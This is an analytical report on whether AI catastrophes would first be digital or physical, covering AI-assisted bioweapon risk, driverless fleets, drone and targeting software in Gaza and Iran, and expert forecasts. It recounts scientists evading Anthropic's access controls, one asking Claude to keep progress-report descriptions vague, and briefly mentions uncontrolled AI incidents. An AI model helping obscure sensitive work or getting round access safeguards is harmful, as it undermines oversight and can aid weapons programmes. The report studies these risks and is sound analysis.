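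In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) takes a position between those who fear an invented supervirus and sceptics such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience designing viruses. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that used to require experts, but can neither invent entirely new ones nor free anyone from relying on laboratory suppliers. He therefore thinks the best defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

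In October Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports his warning and describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a full design task. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI was already making biological weapons meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years.

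The closest thing to real-world evidence came the same month, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude models for research on viruses or toxins that could support biological weapons. The users had hidden their locations because Anthropic does not offer its models in their regions. In one case, they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not assert that anyone meant harm, and the same research could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

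Anthropic thought the cases showed that scientists linked to hostile states were doing sensitive research and regularly getting around its access controls. It did not take the cases as a sign that attacks using Claude were close. In one case, its safeguards limited a researcher to its weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. In two others, the safeguards let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to assess the purpose of advanced research.

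Some reactions went further than this evidence. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, who called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. But Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said in the same article that the company did not know whether anyone had intended to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic itself says most were ordinary civilian science.

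The five cases are weak evidence on whether AI could turn a novice into an attacker, because the people involved were working scientists who had much of what Active Site's novices lacked. Even help with planning and analysis could save such people time, which a laboratory trial of beginners would not measure.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratory work would hold back an attack less if machines did it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories may let untrustworthy people get past practical obstacles that now stop them. Active Site's novices did everything by hand, so their low success rate is no reassurance about automated laboratories.

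Better software can also reduce laboratory work, even without robots. Kaelber gives an example from protein design, which is mainly used for medicines. In 2022 about one design in 1,000 worked, and by 2025 about half did. A team that once had to make and test around 1,000 designs to find a good one may now need only two, although each design is no easier to make and test.

Other specialists expect the physical barrier to last. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI has sped up the knowledge side of biology but laboratory work with dangerous pathogens will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

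These views are compatible if automation changes who faces the barrier. A state or a company can buy robots, but a lone novice would have to persuade the owner of an automated laboratory to do the work, and the owner can ask who the customer is and refuse. The main obstacle would then be access rather than skill. Governments can regulate access more easily, but they would have to do so before such laboratories became cheap and common.

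Laboratory work still appears to stop most novices, but the best evidence for this involves AI models more than a year old. It is a much weaker obstacle for trained scientists, and for a state programme it mainly adds cost and time.

### Before a release

A biological attack takes months or years to prepare, which gives others a chance to notice, but only if they are looking. When Aum Shinrikyo released material from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the group attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

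Purchase screening is meant to make that kind of attention routine. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. This catches people before anyone has been hurt. A supplier can also ask for proof of a customer's identity and workplace, whereas a chatbot usually has only the user's word. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* treats screening as one of several points where the risk could be reduced.

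DNA screening protects people only if suppliers do it, and its legal basis in the United States is weak. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2023 executive order and a 2026 Senate bill as policies that require it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, found gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules for risky research. Lists of known dangers are also less useful against new ones, so the people who maintain the lists have to update them as AI gets better at biological design.

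Even perfect screening would do little to stop a government that can make what it needs. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. The analysis recommends nine layers of defence to cover both threats.

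AI companies now have their own evidence. Anthropic noticed the five research efforts because the scientists had discussed their work with Claude. One researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports. A company can see such conversations only if it keeps records and the user stays on its service.

### After a release

The speed of the damage depends on whether the disease is contagious. The attacker who mailed anthrax in 2001 had to send more letters to reach more people, but a contagious disease passes from person to person, and those spreading it may feel well for days. Even with anthrax, doctors did not identify the first case until 4 October, 16 days after the postmark on the earliest known letters.

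Covid-19 shows how a new disease can outrun the response, whatever its origin. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and Chinese authorities reported a cluster of cases on the 31st. Reported deaths worldwide passed one million, the expert study's threshold for a catastrophe, in late September 2020. Britain did not approve the first vaccine to have completed a large trial until 2 December. If speed is measured by how much damage is done relative to the time needed to stop it, a pandemic can therefore be faster than a cyberattack that is over in an afternoon.

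Disease surveillance is meant to shorten the first part of that delay. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and some cities test sewage, which can reveal an infection before many patients seek help. If each patient infects two others and each round takes five days, as in the earlier example, an outbreak that starts with one case will have infected about 130 people by day 30 and about 1,000 by day 45. Finding it on day 30 instead of day 45 leaves health workers with about an eighth as many cases to trace.

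Surveillance works against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, and does not require predicting what an attacker will do. It cannot prevent the first infections, and an early warning saves few lives if hospitals lack treatments or officials hesitate to act. Guerra also suggests that a country able to respond quickly may deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed.

People would eventually notice a large outbreak, but they might not learn that it was an attack. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters, even though the letters were clearly deliberate. To show that AI had caused an epidemic, investigators would have to find the attacker, work out what a model had contributed, and judge whether the attacker would have failed without it.

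## Can robots and autonomous weapons cause harm at scale yet?

Robots and drones cannot multiply as a virus does, so the harm they can do depends on how many exist, how well they work outside tests, and who may use them. Most civilian robots are either fixed in place or still rare. Armies already own huge numbers of armed drones, so the harm these can do is limited by who has authority to fire, how reliably the drones recognize targets, and whether they can stay in contact with their operators.

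### Civilian robots and the people they injure

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Most are arms bolted to the floor, so they can hurt only people within reach. Suppliers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, many of them for moving goods.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026). Few have ordinary jobs yet. Another firm, IDC, found that 69% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data. But IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%* (2026).

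Robots have killed few people. Larry Layne, of the American workplace safety institute, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) cites several reports that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Unconnected accidents like these cause harm that accumulates, and it would take a great many of them to reach even the lowest threshold for a catastrophe.

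Robots also tend to perform worse in the real world than in simulation, which engineers call the "reality gap". A simulation contains only the situations that its designers included. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not predict that the glass will fall. The gap slows the spread of robots, since companies hesitate to buy machines that fail at simple tasks, but it also makes accidents more likely once companies do buy them.

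Driverless cars meet many situations that their designers did not expect. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Driverless cars have improved greatly since then. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. Waymo has an interest in that result, but even if it is right, an average crash rate is weak evidence of how likely one fault is to affect every car on the same day.

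### One faulty update, thousands of machines

In October 2021 Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to owners who had agreed to test it. The update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking in some cars. Tesla withdrew it within about a day and then recalled 11,704 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

Machines that share software can also fail together without a new update. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo then had about 3,000 taxis nationwide. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars stopped in the road. Stopping protects the passengers, but a row of stopped cars could delay an ambulance.

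A fault in moving cars could be much worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two million cars receive a bad update, 5% of them are on the road when the fault appears, and one in 1,000 of those has a crash that kills one person. That would kill 100 people, twice the number of victims in the Californian and New York laws, although an accident might not fit the kinds of conduct those laws list. To reach the expert study's million deaths, each of the 100,000 moving cars would have to kill ten people.

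Companies can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few cars first. If only 1% of the cars in the example had received it, the expected toll would be one death instead of 100. That precaution fails if the fault stays hidden until something triggers it everywhere, such as a particular date or a loss of signal.

An attacker could trigger a failure on purpose. In 2015 two security researchers remotely cut the power of a Jeep on a highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A moving car carries enough force to kill, so a hijacked fleet would meet Rid's condition that code can only kill through a dangerous machine. This is the most plausible way for civilian machines to cause a large disaster, and it resembles a cyberattack or a software outage more than a robot uprising.

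### What limits armed drones

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A pilot normally steers each one by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal. Manufacturers have responded with drones on long fibre-optic cables, and with software that keeps a drone on its target after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still picks the target, and the software steers only the final part of the flight.

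Letting the software pick targets is harder. According to a Ukrainian developer cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 on the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Newer versions of Maven may do better. Still, the drop in accuracy resembles the reality gap in civilian robots, except that an enemy is deliberately making targets harder to recognize.

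The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Livingstone said they always leave the final decision to a person, because the risk to bystanders is too high. This limit is weaker than the other two because a government losing a war could take only hours to change its rules on who may fire, while better software takes years to develop.

Some weapons already fire without a human deciding on each shot. Since the 1980s, the American Phalanx gun has been able to shoot down missiles automatically as they approach a ship, but it works in a narrow setting where few civilians are likely to be. The best-known claim about an autonomous weapon hunting people comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a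 data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

There is little evidence that autonomous weapons are widely used. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used drones that strike on their own in a few conflicts but have not deployed them widely. Such use is hard to prove because the same drone may have both a manual and an automatic mode, and the wreckage may not show which one was on.

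### Software that recommends targets to people

Much more is known about software that suggests targets and leaves the attack to people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

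If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of those people were marked by mistake. Human approval is a very weak safeguard at 20 seconds per person, a speed at which one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

The American military used Maven on a larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help, and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. The military also used Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while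 The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

On that first day an American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, and UN-backed investigators counted 157. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, relayed in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the main targeting database still listed the site as military, although satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets.

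### When people approve what AI recommends

Suppose AI recommendations speed up a bombing campaign, people approve every strike, and thousands of civilians die. Whether this is an AI catastrophe depends on what would have happened without the software.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army can prepare 50 targets a day by hand or 1,000 with AI. One target in 200 is actually a crowded civilian building, and each mistaken strike kills 150 people. In a ten-day war, planners working by hand would hit 500 targets and kill about 375 civilians by mistake. With AI, they would hit 10,000 targets and kill 7,500. This meets the test for AI causation because so many people would not have died without AI, even though the software made no more mistakes per target than people did.

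If the army would have kept fighting until it had hit all 10,000 targets anyway, AI changed only the pace, because working by hand would have taken 200 days and killed the same 7,500 people. This assumes that the army would learn nothing in those 200 days. After hitting the first school or hospital, a slower army would have time to find and correct the error in its records. Any later strikes that the correction would have prevented would count as caused by AI.

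The Minab strike can also be argued both ways. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old information. A planner working by hand from the same database could easily have made the same mistake, and in 1988, without AI, the crew of an American warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But the officials behind the Bloomberg report list compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. If an extra hour would have led someone to look at the satellite images, the strike passes the test.

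David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That matters a great deal for blame but does not settle whether AI helped cause the deaths, because a person's approval can depend on what the software recommended and how little time it left to decide. Based on the public evidence, AI may have contributed to the deaths, but nobody outside the investigation can show that they would not have happened without it.

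The strike killed three times as many people as the state laws require, though those laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the strike's lawfulness is in dispute. A million deaths would take about 6,400 equally deadly strikes, roughly half the number of targets hit in the war's first month. Mistakes alone are very unlikely to kill that many people. A government that set out to kill civilians could, but it would then be hard to argue that AI was the cause.

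### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text.

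The meeting's Swiss chair called the decision a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. Stanciuc (2026) emphasizes in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the decision stops short of formal treaty negotiations, which Russia blocked. It will therefore not restrain autonomous weapons before 2028, and may not afterwards.

Even a strict treaty might not cover the software used in Gaza and Iran, because a person approves each strike. Much would depend on how the drafters define human control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to preserve "meaningful" control over the use of force. If a 20-second check counts as meaningful, the treaty would change very little.

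### Visible attacks, unclear responsibility

Civilian robots cannot yet cause catastrophic harm unless many of them fail together, which would take a shared fault or a hijacked fleet. For weapons, the main constraint has shifted from building machines to deciding what to attack. AI has eased that constraint considerably but has not removed it. O'Connor notes that by July, the American commander in the region was reporting that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

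Damage can grow quickly in both cases. A faulty update can reach a fleet in hours, and Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. But each strike uses up a weapon, and an attack stops when commanders stop ordering strikes, unless two automated forces are already responding to each other.

People notice explosions and crashes at once, but may not learn why they happened. The American military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school in Minab, an official told Associated Press (2026), but four months later it had not formally accepted blame. By late November it had not published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results of a strike, not whether a person or a machine chose the target. The military that fired the missile holds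 the records that would show what Maven recommended and how long anyone spent looking at it.

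## What forecasters expect, and how the size of the disaster changes the answer

Experts and forecasters have estimated the risk of many kinds of AI catastrophe, but in the largest studies they were not asked which kind would come first. The thresholds for a catastrophe in these studies also range from 50 deaths to about 800 million. Readers have to infer the expected order from answers to other questions, and that order can change with the threshold.

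### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each of the 272 experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity to show how bad a risk might become by late 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 84 declared expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 71 in false information. The experts answered twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

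| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The last range follows from the study's findings that every risk stayed at 5% or more and that false information was not among the five that stayed above 10%. The intervals show how much the panel's average might shift with a different sample of experts, but the uncertainty about the future is much wider.

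The categories in these figures do not match the pathways compared here. "Weapons and cyberattacks", which seems to rank well ahead of false information, covers malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. An expert who feared only a computer worm could have given the same answer as one who feared only an engineered virus, so the 21.0% is not evidence for either the digital or the physical side.

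"False information" covers only AI systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread falsehoods. Three other categories cover deliberate propaganda, personalized falsehoods that leave people unable to agree on basic facts, and scams and targeted manipulation. The 12.8% therefore leaves out most of what people usually mean by an informational attack. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% picked large-scale disinformation and influence and 21.6% picked the loss of a shared reality, not far below the 26.8% who picked weapons and cyberattacks.

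Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". But an expert who expected a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would also have called it catastrophic.

The percentages are averages, so a few very worried people can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the average is 13.5%, although nobody gave an answer near it. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is, and warned that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

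We also can't combine the figures into one overall probability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues reject that estimate because they did not ask the experts about the combined chance and because the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

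The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. "Information" includes telecommunications and data processing as well as publishing. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts thought finance was particularly exposed to fraud and to security flaws and failures in AI systems. Two of the three sectors deal mainly in data or money, which fits the digital-first view, but a sector can be exposed to thousands of small losses without being where the first catastrophe happens.

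### Forecasts of a smaller disaster

The closest thing to a published ranking comes from a panel that considered a much smaller event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). They estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

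Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

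This ranking supports the digital-first view, but the threshold means that most qualifying events will qualify because they killed people. It equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death, compared with $20 million per death in the Californian and New York laws and $100,000 on the expert study's scale. The CrowdStrike outage, which cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, would have fallen far short of the financial threshold. These forecasters apparently expect software to kill dozens of people, perhaps by disrupting a power grid or a hospital. Such an event would cause physical harm by digital means, and the leading cause on their list is an error rather than an attack.

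Prediction markets cover similar ground less carefully, and people on Manifold bet mostly with play money. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave such an incident a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. The AI's own decisions, actions or output must directly cause the incident. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths reach the $1 billion threshold. In May 2026, Manifold's thinly traded *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that an uncontrolled AI system would cause more than $100 million in damage that year.

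*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a 2025 comparison of such questions, shows how quickly the odds fall as the threshold rises. It reports that users of Metaculus, a site where forecasters compete on accuracy, put the chance of an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032 at 80%. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, they put it at 25%. Both questions exclude cases in which a person orders an AI system to do harm, so an AI-assisted biological attack would not count.

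A Manifold market that included misuse put the chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 at 32%. But its rules did not clearly exclude falls in share prices. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model became popular, which on a loose reading would already meet the damage threshold. The markets also contradicted one another. Traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000, although the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

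### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Biological risk has been studied more carefully. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

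The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, and thought it would fall to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate applies only to this scenario, not to the virology-test scenario, where the risk was 1.5%.

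Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to match the virologists on that test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast means their estimate should already be 1.5%. However, Active Site's laboratory trial later found that novices who could use o3 and similar models completed the core tasks no more often than those without AI. The experts may have overestimated how much practical help a model that did well on a written test would give.

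A yearly chance of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years. If both panels were right, epidemics could account for only about a third of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and the rest would have to come from cyberattacks and other weapons. This is weak evidence for the digital side, because the panels consisted of different people, who may have had very different levels of concern.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a separate estimate for attackers acting alone. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper estimates would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of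 about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Nearly all of the expected harm therefore comes from an event that would not happen in most decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, covered even larger disasters. Its 169 superforecasters and experts debated long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing one, compared with 3% for specialists in biological risk.

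The specialists expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. Yet they gave higher chances of catastrophe and extinction than the superforecasters. There were only 14 specialists, so a few unusual answers could have produced this pattern.

The table below arranges some of the main estimates roughly by the size of the event.

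| Forecast | What counts | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, October 2025 | $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million | To the end of 2030 | 71% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3% at baseline |
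| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm | To late 2030 | 21.0% |
| 2022 tournament, AI catastrophe | About 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Death of a tenth of humanity | To 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

Both estimates run to 2030, but the one for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times the tournament's estimate for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues attribute the tournament's lower figures partly to its much higher threshold. Their own experts may also have been more worried, and three years of AI progress separated the two studies.

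### How well earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the tournament's participants on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their short-term records give little reason to prefer one group's view of catastrophe.

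Forecasters seem to have made more consistent mistakes about AI itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that models improved much more than people had expected on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. People also expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on written questions, but they overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work.

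These errors suggest that forecasters have underestimated what AI can do on a computer and assumed too readily that the same skill carries over to physical work. If the pattern continues, they will underestimate digital harms relative to biological ones. But a few cases are weak evidence, and forecasters overestimated progress on a well-known programming test, where the best model scored 81% against a median forecast of 88%.

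Questions about actual disasters have produced even less evidence. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. This is only weak evidence that 1% was accurate, since it probably would not have happened even if the true chance had been 10%.

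Another problem is that the question required people to agree on the cause, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required somebody to blame a government. A disaster caused by AI would not count if AI's role was unproven. This matters most for disasters caused by false information, because its effects are the hardest to prove.

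### The chance that one pathway comes first

The formula *p* / (*p* + *d*), for the chance that the first catastrophe is physical and not digital, extends to any number of pathways if they are independent and their yearly rates stay constant. The chance that pathway *i* produces the first catastrophe is

P(*i* first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ),

where λᵢ is the average number of catastrophes a year on pathway *i* and *n* is the number of pathways. The formula works because, in any short period before the first catastrophe, each pathway's chance of producing it is proportional to its rate. If one pathway has four times the rate of another, it is four times as likely to end the wait, however long the wait has lasted.

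In the model that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow from insurance, harmful events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The rate of catastrophes is then

rate of all harmful events × chance that one exceeds the threshold.

The following invented rates show that the order can change even when both thresholds are sums of money:

| Threshold | Digital events a year | Biological events a year | Chance that the first is digital | Average wait for the first |
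|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | About 5 years |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 44% | About 220 years |

At $1 billion, the digital share is 0.2 / 0.21, or 95%. At $100 billion, it is 0.002 / 0.0045, or 44%. Two people could agree on all four rates and still disagree about whether the first catastrophe will be digital, because one is thinking of a bad year for an insurance company and the other of a global disaster.

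Real forecasts show a similar effect. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), Metaculus users in June 2022 gave AI a 3.06% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, meaning that a tenth of humanity dies, and biotechnology 2.21%. For the near-extinction of humanity the figures were 1.56% and 0.07%. AI was only 1.4 times as likely as biotechnology to cause the smaller disaster but 22 times as likely to cause the larger one. (Neither category separates digital from physical harm, so this is evidence about thresholds and not about which pathway leads.)

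### How often large losses become enormous ones

The invented rates depend on an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Researchers often describe very large losses with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). A low α means a heavy tail, so enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones. Raising the threshold a hundredfold divides the rate by 100^α. In the example, the digital rate falls a hundredfold, so its α is 1, while the biological rate falls only fourfold, so its α is about 0.3.

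Past data breaches suggest that digital losses could have a heavier tail than the example assumes. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated α at about 0.7 in a 2010 study of the number of personal records stolen in each breach. With that value, the digital rate at $100 billion would be about 0.008 instead of 0.002, and the first catastrophe would have a 76% chance of being digital. That chance drops below half only if α is above about 0.95.

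However, the money lost per stolen record varies, and researchers disagree about the shape of the tail of breach sizes. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found in 2016 that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well. Such a distribution can look like a power law over a limited range, but the largest events eventually become much rarer than a power law would predict. That would lower the digital share again at high thresholds.

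Epidemic death tolls also have a very heavy tail. In a 2020 paper, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied 72 epidemics and pandemics from antiquity to the present. They found that the largest were so much deadlier than the rest that the average toll of past outbreaks is a poor guide to what to expect. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and a single new record can change the average of all the earlier cases. Real tolls, however, cannot exceed the number of people alive.

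Their data cover epidemics that had already become large, mostly from natural causes. Few deliberate attacks are on record, and the worst modern ones by individuals or cults infected only a small number of people. The evidence therefore supports a heavy tail for contagious disease, but we can't tell from it how often an attacker would start an outbreak, or whether the biological tail is heavier than the digital one by as much as the example assumes.

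### Planning for losses without a precedent

On its own, a four-year record without an AI catastrophe can rule out only very high rates of such disasters. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nobody has documented an AI-caused disaster that cost more than $100 billion, apart from falls in share prices. But if such disasters happened at an average rate of 0.75 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. The record is even less useful for showing which of two low rates is higher.

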